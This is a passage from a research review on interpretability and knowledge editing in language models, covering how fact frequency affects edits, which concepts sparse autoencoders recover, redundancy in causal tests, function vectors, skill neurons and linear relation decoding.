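A likely reason is that a well-learned answer competes with the new one. For about 16% of CounterFact facts, the unedited model gave the true answer no higher probability than the false replacement, so an edit faced little competition from the true answer. Related knowledge can also bring the old answer back, and there is more of it for a famous subject. In 50 simulated conversations about topics close to an edited fact, Llama-2-7B-chat returned to the original answer in 38% of cases.

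A third study found a small advantage for common facts. In *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?* (2025), Yi, Lever and colleagues took medical triples from a clinical database and counted how many documents in PubMed, a large collection of biomedical papers, mentioned both the subject and the object of each triple. These are ROME's results on the study's test set.

| Documents mentioning both | Test facts | Success on edited prompt | Success on reworded prompts |
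|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 22,952 | 98.0% | 68.4% |
| 10 to 99 | 4,110 | 98.1% | 70.1% |
| 100 to 999 | 1,103 | 98.6% | 72.5% |
| 1,000 or more | 210 | 98.7% | 72.5% |

Frequency made almost no difference on the prompt used for the edit. On reworded prompts, the rarest facts scored about four points lower than the most common. The rarest group is too small to establish that difference on its own, but the next-rarest group has over a thousand facts and an almost identical score.

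Rarity may not be the cause, however. About 90% of the rarest facts were one-to-many, with several correct objects for the same subject and relation. For example, hypertension is associated with heart disease, stroke and kidney disease, but a model that answers "stroke" when the test expects "heart disease" is marked wrong. Before any editing, models answered facts with a single correct object about equally well whether the facts were rare or common. Some of the apparent effect of frequency therefore comes from the kinds of relation that are rare.

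The conflict between Pan's and Ma's findings is harder to explain. Both groups used page views as a proxy for fame and tested MEMIT, so neither the proxy nor the method can fully explain it. But they edited different kinds of facts. A news item may be new to a model even when its subject is famous, so there is no old answer to displace. CounterFact edits contradict long-established facts, which the model has probably learned best when the subject is famous. This difference would reconcile the two findings, but nobody has tested it.

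### Damage to other facts

Popularity may matter more for an edit's side effects. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented facts about 200 entities. The models recalled about 99% of these facts correctly, so a known-fact filter would have removed almost none of them. In one set of facts, a few entities had many relations and most had few, much as in real knowledge, while in the other the relations were spread more evenly.

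The researchers then edited the models with ROME and measured how far accuracy fell across all the facts. In the uneven set, the rank correlation between a subject's number of relations and the drop in accuracy was 0.82, 0.89 and 0.94 for models with 6, 12 and 24 layers. In the even set, where subjects differed less, the correlations were only 0.26 to 0.33.

Edits to well-connected subjects probably do more damage partly because those subjects have more facts to lose. Most of the damage fell on other facts about the edited subject. Depending on the model, only 17% to 57% of those facts kept their original answer, compared with at least 99% of facts that shared only the relation. Even if each fact is equally likely to change, a subject with forty facts can lose more of them than a subject with four. The correlation therefore does not show that each fact about a well-connected subject is more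 fragile.

CounterFact's specificity test would miss most of this damage because it checks facts about other subjects. An edit to the Eiffel Tower's location could leave the model's answer about the Louvre's location unchanged and still corrupt its answers about the tower's height or architect.

Zhang and colleagues studied real facts, but with fine-tuning instead of ROME. They trained four models on false statements, such as that Lyon is the capital of France, then checked facts up to five links away that the model had previously answered correctly. Of roughly 139,000 answers, 36% became wrong. Facts with popular objects were more likely to change in all four models.

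It is less clear whether updating a popular fact also does more damage elsewhere. That pattern was clearest in Qwen3.5-9B and noisier in the other models. But in a later experiment with ten updates per group, apparently on the same Qwen model, updates to rare facts corrupted an average of 85.1% of the checked answers, compared with 80.5% for popular ones.

The known-fact filter could also have influenced the main result. A model that often guesses "United States" will be right about many facts with that popular object, and a guess may be easier to change than a well-learned answer. Rare answers are harder to guess, so those that pass the filter may be unusually hard to change. The updates were also much more destructive than a typical ROME edit, so precise editing methods may not produce the same pattern.

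Other side effects were either worse for obscure facts or about the same for both groups. Pan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 averaged 41% on reasoning benchmarks after MEMIT edits to facts about famous subjects, and 36% after edits to facts about obscure ones. With AlphaEdit, the average was 55% for both. In Yi's biomedical tests, ROME left about 84% of unrelated predictions unchanged, whether the edited fact was rare or common.

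### The direction and size of the bias

These figures give a rough estimate of how much testing only famous subjects could bias a study's results. Suppose 80% of the target population consists of facts about subjects that are not famous, but a study tests only facts about famous ones. With Pan's results for AlphaEdit on Llama 3.1, the study would overstate edit success by 0.8 × 6, or about 5 points. Keeping only facts the model already knows would bias the result in the opposite direction, by at most 4 points. With Ma's results, a study restricted to the most heavily linked subjects would understate ROME's average success on reworded CounterFact prompts by about 21 points.

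Oversampling famous subjects is therefore unlikely to explain the high success rates in editing papers. The estimates that show higher success for famous subjects show only a small difference, and ROME's success on the edited prompt is close to 100% even for very rare biomedical facts. If researchers test for damage to other facts about the same subject, a famous sample would probably make editing look worse than it is for the average fact.

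The case for an upward bias is stronger for clean encoding, where Merullo's results suggest that common relations look unusually tidy. The studies here do not show whether fame makes a fact's causal location sharper. Park and Jo linked confidence to stronger tracing effects but did not sort facts by fame, and none of the editing studies traced popular and obscure facts separately.

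## Which concepts sparse autoencoders find and miss

The editing studies began with lists of facts that researchers had drawn up and filtered. Training a sparse autoencoder also acts as an inclusion filter, strongly favouring concepts that appear often, even though researchers don't choose the concepts in advance. The autoencoder learns features from a model's internal activity on a large amount of text, and researchers inspect them afterwards.

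### Why frequent concepts come first

An autoencoder takes in a vector $x$ of the model's activity and rebuilds it as a weighted sum of feature directions:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $b$ is a constant. Researchers call the full set of directions a dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model from that year, by minimizing the average of

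$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity penalty, increases the loss in proportion to the strength of each active feature, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could activate thousands of features for every token, most of them hard to interpret. Even in the dictionary of 34 million features, fewer than 300 were active on an average token when the penalty was used.

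Nothing in this objective reflects how important a concept is. It is an average over the training text, so a concept affects it only when the concept appears. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, work through the simplest case. Suppose each concept is either present or absent, each feature stands for one concept, and leaving a concept out costs 1 whenever it appears. Giving the concept its own feature cuts that cost to $\lambda$. If the concept appears in a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, the feature therefore saves, on average,

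$$p_i\,(1-\lambda)$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, a feature for a concept that appears once in a thousand tokens lowers the loss by an average of 0.0009 per token. For a concept that appears once in a million tokens, the reduction is a thousand times smaller. An autoencoder with $N$ features therefore has the lowest loss when they represent the $N$ most frequent concepts.

This derivation assumes that concepts never overlap and that they all produce equally strong activity. In practice, a rare concept that strongly affects the model's activity might get a feature sooner. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves a similar result for concepts whose directions overlap, showing that a dictionary recovers more concepts as it grows, starting with the most frequent. The theorem assumes that a model's activity is a sum of a few separate concepts at a time, and that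 researchers allow the right number of active features.

### The completeness test

To test how many concepts their dictionaries covered, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet short prompts that each named a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded the five most active features on the last token. The model then described what each feature responded to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. For Feynman, "mid-20th-century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just pass, but "mid-20th-century physicists" alone would fail.

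Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. The model's ignorance can't explain the missing 40%, though it might explain why a fact fails a known-fact filter. A researcher who treated the dictionary as a list of what the model knows about London would miss those boroughs.

To see what determines whether a concept gets a feature, the researchers took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They compared each concept's coverage with how often its name appeared in text similar to the training data. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had features, while rarely mentioned ones did not.

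In all four categories, concepts had a 50% chance of having a corresponding feature at roughly the same threshold, a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of active features. The number of active features can be much smaller than the dictionary size, because many features in the larger dictionaries never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

| Features in dictionary | Silent | Active | Even chance near one mention per |
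|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1.0 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | 12 million tokens |

By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion active features, more than 80 times as many as the largest dictionary had. The training text would probably have to grow too. If a concept must appear a fixed number of times for an autoencoder to learn it, the amount of text needed rises in proportion to the number of features.

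The threshold is only approximate. Some features the researchers counted as silent may represent concepts too rare to appear in ten million tokens. The mention counts were also crude, since a search for the metal "lead" finds the verb as well.

A larger limitation is that the test was itself selective. It covered only concepts that a single word expresses with little ambiguity, because a text search can count those. The dictionaries also contain more abstract features, including one for addition in computer code, but nobody knows whether the same threshold holds for concepts that take a sentence to describe.

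### What a missing feature means

Templeton and colleagues warn that a concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstructed activity. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A London borough without its own feature might be represented similarly, by "London" combined with something about the borough's location.

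A feature can also fail to activate when its concept is present. Peng and colleagues found an example in an embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. In a dictionary of 512 features, one feature responded to words beginning with "a", including 96% of those beginning with "ab". In a dictionary of 2,048 features, the best match for "a" responded to only 24% of the "ab" words, because a more specialized feature responded to most of them instead. Anyone who relied on the general feature would have concluded that the model usually failed to detect the first letter of "about". The general feature responded to more "ab" words again in much larger dictionaries, and the problem disappeared when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use more features at once.

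In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) conclude that an inactive feature does not prove that the information is absent. A search could fail because researchers looked at the wrong part of the model, the dictionary's constraints don't suit the concept, the training text contained too few examples of it, or the encoder failed to activate a feature that is in the dictionary.

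Templeton and colleagues also warn about frequency. They trained the autoencoders on text very similar to Claude 3 Sonnet's training text, so an element that was rare for the autoencoder was rare for the model too. If the autoencoder has no feature for a rare element, it may have seen too few examples, or the model may never have formed a clean direction for that element. The gap is a fault of the tool in the first case but partly a finding about the model in the second, which would fit Merullo and colleagues' evidence that models encode common relations more simply. The borough test doesn't settle this either, because a model can know a borough without giving it a clean direction.

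### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can separate these explanations by using synthetic activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated data from 3,200 artificial concepts, each with its own random direction. The most frequent appeared in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about 0.0003%. Common and rare concepts had equally clean directions, so any gap in how well the autoencoder recovered them would be due to the autoencoder.

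They then trained four types of autoencoder, each with 3,200 features. Three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of the concepts. The best type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active on each input, recovered 43%. Almost all the concepts that each type recovered were among the most frequent. Yet each autoencoder explained about 71% of the variation in the data, which researchers might take as a sign of success.

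Every dictionary had room for every concept, so lack of room can't explain these results. Frequency largely determines which concepts these autoencoders find, but they can also miss nearly everything for other reasons. When the researchers made all 3,200 concepts equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three types recovered almost none, with one finding only three concepts.

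The researchers set TopK to use 20 features at a time, which was the true average. TopK wouldn't have this advantage with a language model, because nobody knows the right number for a real model. In another synthetic experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when the number of features rose from 20 to 50.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test with 16,384 artificial concepts, some of which are more specific versions of others, as "golden retriever" is of "dog". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend dictionaries of only 4,096 features because, they argue, dictionaries for language models always have fewer features than the model has concepts. None of the autoencoder types they tested was perfect. The type whose features best matched the true concepts reconstructed the data poorly, and another type improved its reconstruction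 without learning the concepts. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary covers the model's concepts.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), which used labelled photographs of birds, reports that an autoencoder learned no feature for purple underparts. The study attributes this to how few of the photographed birds had them. This is a single example from image models, but it fits the pattern in the synthetic tests.

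### Whether larger dictionaries close the gap

Peng and colleagues give the most optimistic evidence, which suggests that larger autoencoders keep most of the common concepts and add rarer ones. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on two embedding models. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature autoencoders had a close match in every larger autoencoder, and more frequent features were more likely to persist. The two largest sizes were best at identifying cities and biological species.

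Some of the improvement in a test like this can come from chance, since a larger dictionary has more candidates for the best match. In the bird study, even an untrained autoencoder scored better as its dictionary grew. Peng and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing the best feature on one part of the data and scoring it on another.

Extra features may also refine a common concept instead of capturing a rare one. Michaud and colleagues point out that some concepts may not be single directions. A model might represent the time of day as a circle, for instance, with midnight next to one in the morning. An autoencoder can cover the circle roughly with four features or more finely with 24, and each extra feature reduces the error slightly. If the circle is common enough, refining it may reduce the total error more than giving a rare concept its first feature.

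To find out how bad this could get, they let the frequency of the $i$-th most common concept fall in proportion to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the error on each concept fall in proportion to $n^{-\beta}$ when it has $n$ features. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of concepts that receive any feature grows more slowly than the dictionary:

$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a dictionary ten times as large covers about 5.4 times as many concepts. In one simulation, a single curved concept took up most of the capacity, and a dictionary of 100 million features covered only 3 million concepts.

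Michaud and colleagues leave open whether curved concepts take up much of a sparse autoencoder's capacity in real models. When they let the points in their artificial data vary in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the autoencoders soon stopped gaining from extra features. If curved concepts in real models vary in the same way, they would take up little capacity.

### The unexplained remainder

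Even Templeton's dictionaries left up to 35% of the variation in Claude's activity unexplained. Researchers call this remainder "dark matter". *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) measured how much of the autoencoders' error a linear function of the original activity could predict in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B.

If a concept has its own direction in the model's activations but no feature in the sparse autoencoder, the autoencoder's reconstruction should leave out that direction, and a linear function of the activations should be able to predict the resulting error. Engels and colleagues found that they could predict about half of the error this way, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% across autoencoders. The rest was non-linear. They could predict the size of the error much better, often explaining over 90% of its variance.

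The non-linear part looks harder to remove. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, it stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew by several orders of magnitude with the number of active features held fixed. A new autoencoder trained on the non-linear error reconstructed its input less well than one trained on the linear error, and its features were less interpretable. The researchers infer that the non-linear part contains fewer undiscovered concepts of the ordinary kind. If they are right, larger dictionaries will keep finding rare concepts but still leave part of the model's activity unexplained.

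Most tokens that a small dictionary reconstructs badly are also reconstructed badly by a large one. Attribution graphs, such as those of Lindsey and colleagues, work only when the features capture enough of the model's activity, so if researchers exclude prompts with large errors, they will tend to exclude the same ones whichever dictionary they use.

### Frequent features are more stable

Two autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features if they start from different random numbers. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, measured how this depends on frequency. They trained TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M, a small language model, and paired features from separate runs by the similarity of their directions, where 1 means identical.

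| Activations per million tokens | Features | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

The differences are in meaning as well as geometry. Song and colleagues had a language model rate how similar the explanations of paired features were on a 10-point scale. Pairs with a geometric similarity above roughly 0.58 averaged about 8, while pairs below 0.2 averaged around 2, so the features in the latter pairs usually represented different things.

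Whether a dictionary contains a particular rare feature therefore depends partly on its random starting point. A researcher who can't find a rare concept in one dictionary might find it in another that differs only in that starting point. The rarest group in the table has only 127 features, and their similarities vary widely, with some recurring almost exactly. But the table probably understates the problem, because it omits concepts that received no feature in either run.

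In synthetic data, the number of features that sparse autoencoders learned for a group of concepts grew roughly as the group's frequency to the power of 1.4, so a group that appeared twice as often got about 2.6 times as many features. Common groups could end up with more features than concepts while rare groups still had too few.

### Training on one subject

If frequency in the training text determines which concepts an autoencoder learns, researchers can change what it learns by changing the text. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models on about 195,000 medical questions and answers. They compared these with general-purpose autoencoders from the public Gemma Scope collection.

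The medical autoencoders explained 15% to 20% more of the variation and left a smaller, less linear error, as one would expect if they had picked up concepts the general ones missed. They had features for infectious mononucleosis, fractures of the femur and loss of taste. For comparison, O'Neill and colleagues list general features that were active on clinical text, including features for the word "often", the articles "a" and "an", and forms of the verb "get".

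O'Neill and colleagues chose these examples, so the contrast may be sharper than it would be in a random sample. The new training text is also biased, because about 183,000 of its 195,000 items came from a single set of medical entrance exam questions. A disease that examiners seldom ask about would still be rare in it.

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) started with a general autoencoder. For physics, they used a sample of 9,200 tokens from research papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of similar web text, then trained the autoencoder further on that text. Its features then covered a larger share of the rare words in physics papers than the features of an autoencoder given extra training on general text.

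They also changed the objective, because even within physics an ordinary average favours the common concepts. For a batch of $N$ examples with losses $L_j$, their "tilted" loss is

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\,tL_j}\right)$$

A large $t$ gives most of the weight to the examples on which the autoencoder has the highest loss. If nine examples have a loss of 1 and the tenth has a loss of 3, the ordinary average is 1.2, but the tilted loss with $t = 5$ is about 2.5. Missing a rare concept therefore raises the tilted loss much more than it raises the average. Muhamed and colleagues report that the tilted loss gives more balanced coverage of common and rare concepts, but that researchers can control each concept somewhat less precisely.

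Training a sparse autoencoder on a chosen subject, such as physics or medicine, lets it find less common concepts in that subject. Concepts in other subjects must be as common as before, or more common, for the autoencoder to find them, so this training helps only with subjects that researchers think to choose.

### Showcase features and random ones

The best-known features are those that papers present as examples. Templeton and colleagues open their analysis with four, which respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. They say that they chose these four because they are straightforward to interpret, and that they are not representative.

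For each feature, another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated about 1,000 texts on which the feature was active. When a feature was strongly active, its concept was nearly always present, but weak activity was less reliable. It was harder to measure whether a feature responds every time its concept appears, which a researcher would need to know before concluding from an inactive feature that the concept is absent.

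They also compared 100 randomly chosen features with 100 randomly chosen neurons. Claude 3 Opus explained each one from examples, then used the explanation to predict its activity on new text. The predictions were significantly better for the features, so interpretable features like the four showcase examples were not rare in the dictionary.

However, a random sample of features represents only the dictionary it was drawn from. Concepts can be left out when the autoencoder learns its features and again when researchers choose which features to show. Random sampling removes only the second source of bias, because a sample can't include a feature for a borough if the autoencoder never learned one.

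A high interpretability score may also be too easy to get. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on real language models but forced each feature's direction to stay close to a random starting direction, so that at most 36% of its squared length could come from training. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Because the restricted autoencoders score almost as well, they are a harder baseline to beat than neurons.

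## Do the methods carry over to procedures and diffuse knowledge?

A sparse autoencoder can miss a concept because the concept is rare, and researchers can also miss knowledge because of how a model encodes it. The second risk seems greatest for procedures such as the chemist's synthesis, which have several steps and no single word that completes them. But knowledge can be procedural without being hard to localize, or hard to localize without being procedural.

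### Content and encoding

Procedural knowledge is knowledge of how to carry out a task in steps, as opposed to knowledge of a single fact. "Diffuse" describes how a model holds knowledge, whether procedural or factual. Knowledge is compact if some small part of the model accounts for it under a stated measure, which may involve reading, intervening or editing, and diffuse if no small part does. Researchers have found candidates for all four combinations.

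| | Compact | Diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Fact** | A country's capital, which a single linear function can usually read from the model's representation of the country | A company's chief executive, which no linear function in the same line of research could read reliably |
| **Procedure** | Giving the opposite of a word, which the combined output of ten attention heads can trigger | Counting the colours in a list of three words, which no single hidden state could fully trigger |

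The entries on the right record failed searches, so a better method or a different unit of analysis could move them to the left. *The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compares neurons with sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2 2B. Switching off the neurons that a leading method selected for a fact lowered the probability of the right answer by 45% on average, while switching off selected features lowered it by 85%. Switching off only the most active feature lowered it by about 60%, roughly three times the effect of a single neuron. A fact that looks diffuse in neurons can therefore look compact in features, though part of the difference may arise because removing one feature changes the activity of many neurons at once.

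### How redundancy hides knowledge

Suppose a model has two internal paths to the answer "Seattle", and either is enough. The probability of "Seattle" is 90% with both paths working, 88% with one and 5% with neither. A researcher who removes either path alone sees a drop of 2 points. If the researcher keeps only components with an effect of at least 10 points, both paths look irrelevant, although removing them together lowers the probability by 85 points.

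*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) discusses this problem, which philosophers call overdetermination. In the standard example, two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if one throw is removed, so a test that removes one throw at a time finds no cause. In a network, two neurons might both activate a third whose activity soon levels off, so the second neuron adds little to the effect of the first.

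Causal tracing instead corrupts the input and then restores one part of the model. The table compares the two kinds of test on three invented models. In each, the probability of the right answer is 90% when every part works and 5% when none do. The figures are changes in this probability, in percentage points.

| How the parts combine | Remove one part | Restore one part |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two parts is enough | 2 | 83 |
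| Both of two parts are needed | 85 | 0 |
| Fifty parts contribute equally | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Restoration does detect the redundant paths, but each one appears to account for nearly the whole answer, so a researcher who stopped after finding one would report that the fact is stored compactly. Restoration misses parts that work only together, and neither test finds much when fifty parts each contribute a little. Meng and colleagues encountered something like the last case in their original tracing experiments, when restoring one module's output did almost nothing and they had to restore ten at a time.

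A model can also have a backup, a part that takes over when another fails. Removing parts one at a time reveals the main part if the backup is imperfect, but removing the backup has no effect until the main part is gone. When Mueller wrote, researchers had found backups in language models but not overdetermination, where two parts are each sufficient at the same time. Mueller adds that the effects of a network's parts usually add together, so most removals have some measurable effect. Hochman and colleagues later found that a second set of layers can often produce the same fact. This is closer to overdetermination, though the model may not use both sets in an ordinary run.

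One remedy is to remove parts in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A model with 1,024 attention heads has 523,776 pairs and about 178 million sets of three. Mueller therefore suggests building up sets greedily, testing on more varied inputs, and activating parts where they are normally inactive as well as removing them where they are active.

Mueller argues against a general rule of accepting a few missed components to keep the search manageable, because models may encode some kinds of phenomena redundantly more often than others. The missed cases would then differ systematically from the ones researchers find, which would create selection bias.

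The methods can also miss parts of a procedure, because researchers often keep a component only if it changes the final answer, which can discard components that prepare an intermediate step. Mueller re-examined a circuit for continuing numbered lists in a small model, Pythia-70M. The published circuit included a feature for succession, the step from one item to the next, but nothing that fed into it. Mueller then measured effects on that feature instead of on the output, and found that features for particular numbers fed features for lists of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences.

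### Addition in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known example of a compact procedure is a feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. In computer code, it activates on the names of functions that add numbers. For example, it activates on "bar" when the code defines "bar" as a function that adds its two inputs, but not when "bar" multiplies them.

The feature also responds to functions that add indirectly, by calling another function. It was active on "bar" when "bar" contained no addition of its own but called "foo", which added. It was inactive when "bar" called a function that multiplied. The feature therefore cannot simply be responding to a plus sign next to the name.

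To test whether the model uses the feature, the researchers gave the model code that multiplied 1 by 2 and set the feature to five times its normal maximum. The model's answer changed from 2 to 3, and its explanation described the function as returning a sum. The feature was also among the ten that contributed most when the model ran code containing an addition function.

This is good evidence that one direction in the model's activity can represent which operation to perform, but it does not show where the model performs it. In their benchmark, which used different models, Mueller and colleagues found at most weak evidence of a carried 1 in two-digit addition. A model could represent "add these" compactly and still do the arithmetic in a way that current methods cannot trace.

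### Function vectors

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of compact trigger for many tasks. They used prompts that teach a task by example, such as a list of words with their opposites followed by a new word. For each attention head in GPT-J, they averaged the output over many such prompts. They then shuffled the answers in the examples so that the model could no longer infer the task, and inserted each head's average output to measure how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

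The ten heads with the largest average effects, out of 448, supplied the function vector for every task. For a task $t$, it is the sum of those heads' average outputs:

$$v_t = \sum_{(l,j) \in A} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{lj}$$

Here $A$ is the set of ten heads and $\bar{a}^{\,t}_{lj}$ is the average output of head $j$ in layer $l$ on that task. Adding the vector for opposites to the model's activity on a prompt with no examples makes the model more likely to output the opposite of the current word.

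On six tasks, the vectors raised average accuracy without examples from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J never continued "When I think of x, I usually" with the opposite of x without the vector, but it did so 61% of the time with it.

Todd and colleagues state that a function vector triggers a task rather than performing it. Adding the vector worked well in early or middle layers but had much less effect in late layers, presumably because too few layers remained to carry out the task. The vector resembles the name used to call a function in code, which can be short even when the function is long. A compact function vector is therefore compatible with a diffuse procedure.

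The six main tasks also make the method look more accurate than it is across a wider set. The researchers called these tasks representative, and they included capitals, plurals and French translations. On 34 further tasks, however, GPT-J's accuracy with the vector was 46.1%. The average over all 40 is about 48%, nearly 10 points below the main result. Even within the six, accuracy ranged from 20% for the past tense to 83% for capitals, a test of factual recall.

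Combining vectors worked for some tasks but not others. To build a vector for "give the capital of the last country in the list", the researchers added the vectors for copying the last item and giving the capital of the first, then subtracted the vector for copying the first. With the combined vector, the model was right 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it was given ten examples. For translating the last word into French, the same method reached 6%, compared with 45% with examples.

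### Tasks that one vector does not carry

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested task representations closely related to function vectors on three Gemma 3 models. They copied the hidden state at the last token before the answer from a prompt with examples into one without. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, this worked better when the original prompt contained more examples, so the state evidently carried what the model had learned from them.

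The exceptions were two counting tasks, one with colours and one with fruit. The models learned both from examples, but even with 32 examples, the copied state recovered less than half of the models' accuracy. Function vectors gave consistent results, and the same two tasks were hard to transfer in Qwen 3 models. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires a model to keep track of intermediate results, which a single state may not hold. Overwriting a hidden state could also erase information the model needs, but function vectors, which add to a state instead of replacing it, did poorly on these tasks too.

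Tasks with several different parts gave a similar result. When a prompt required one operation on the first word and another on the second, the copied state restored only the first operation. Information about later parts appeared at the commas before them, but copying the states at those commas also failed to restore the whole task. But a simple classifier could identify the task from almost any token. A task can therefore be easy to identify throughout a prompt even when the information that makes the model perform it appears only at certain points.

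The ten heads may not be the only ones that work, either. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selected heads by how far their output on a task departs from their usual output. For one language task, only two of the ten heads matched those selected by Todd and colleagues' method, but the best vector from each set scored 0.40. This suggests redundancy among heads, although one task cannot show how common it is.

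### Skill neurons

Researchers have also looked for skills in individual neurons. In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) studied RoBERTa, an earlier model that fills in missing words, on seven tasks that require a label, such as whether a film review is positive or which topic a news item belongs to. For each task, they first trained a short sequence of artificial tokens that prompts the model to do it. They then tried to predict the label from each neuron, using only whether its activity on those tokens was above or below its average.

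On one sentiment task, the best neuron was right 91.6% of the time, almost the same as the full model's 91.8%. On another, with more than two labels, a simple classifier using only the top few neurons reached 56%, compared with 70% for the full model. Adding noise to the most predictive neurons hurt performance much more than adding noise to random ones, so the model seems to use them. Neurons important for one sentiment task also tended to matter for the others.

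These are skills in a limited sense, because the model makes one decision and stops. *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild* (2025) also found small groups of neurons whose activity correlates with particular skills, but this correlation does not show that the model needs those neurons.

A probe can read a skill from parts of a model's activity that the model does not need for that skill. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) identified the few coordinates of a model's activity from which a probe could best read a skill, and replaced them with their average values. Accuracy on the skill did not change in any of 32 cases, even when the researchers replaced as many as 256 coordinates. Either the model did not use those coordinates, or it had the same information elsewhere. Because the information may be redundant, the test cannot show which explanation is correct.

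### Facts that resist a linear map

Facts vary as much as procedures do. Merullo and colleagues' work on frequency built on *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023), which tested 47 relations in GPT-J. Hernandez and colleagues fitted one linear function to each relation and counted how often it gave the same answer as the model. In 48% of the relations, the function matched the model's answer for most subjects.

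The other relations can be very different. For example, GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers more than 6% of the time. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the model may need several layers to choose among so many possible names. Facts about chief executives fit the triple format as well as facts about capital cities do, so the format does not guarantee a simple encoding.

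Rule-like word changes can be simpler than many facts. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that multiplying by a single matrix could approximate how GPT-J and Llama-7B inflect words almost as well as the full linear function, which also adds a constant.

However, the share of relations that look linear depends on the method. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) used more examples per relation and a different training objective, and found linear structure in the vectors that models use to output answers, where Hernandez and colleagues had reported none. Hernandez and colleagues had estimated each function from eight examples, so some of their failures may come from the estimate rather than the model.

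*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why linear functions work better for some relations than others. In OLMo-3-7B, a linear function matched the model's answer for 87.5% of capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. The researchers gave the model a neutral prompt that doesn't specify a relation, "{} is known for", and measured how readily each subject's representation brought up the answer. Across 28 relations, this measure correlated at 0.74 with how well linear functions matched the model's answers.

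If this is right, linear methods work best for the facts a subject most readily calls to mind. Choosing famous subjects is then only part of the bias, because even a famous person has facts they are not known for. Rohweder and colleagues also found that a linear function's score can make a relation look easier than it is. The score is based only on the first token of the model's answer, and for 54 of the 91 people in the university relation, that token was "University".

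### Removing the ability to program

The strongest recent claim that a broad skill is compact concerns programming. Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, estimated how much each weight in a model mattered for predicting code. They took the top 0.5%, excluded any weight that was also in the top 0.5% for Wikipedia text, and set the rest of that group to zero. As a control, they zeroed other weights, matched in number and size. The table gives scores for Llama-3.1-8B.

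| Weights set to zero | Programming | School mathematics | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8 | 81.5 | 78.6 |
| Coding region | 0.0 | 18.0 | 68.4 |
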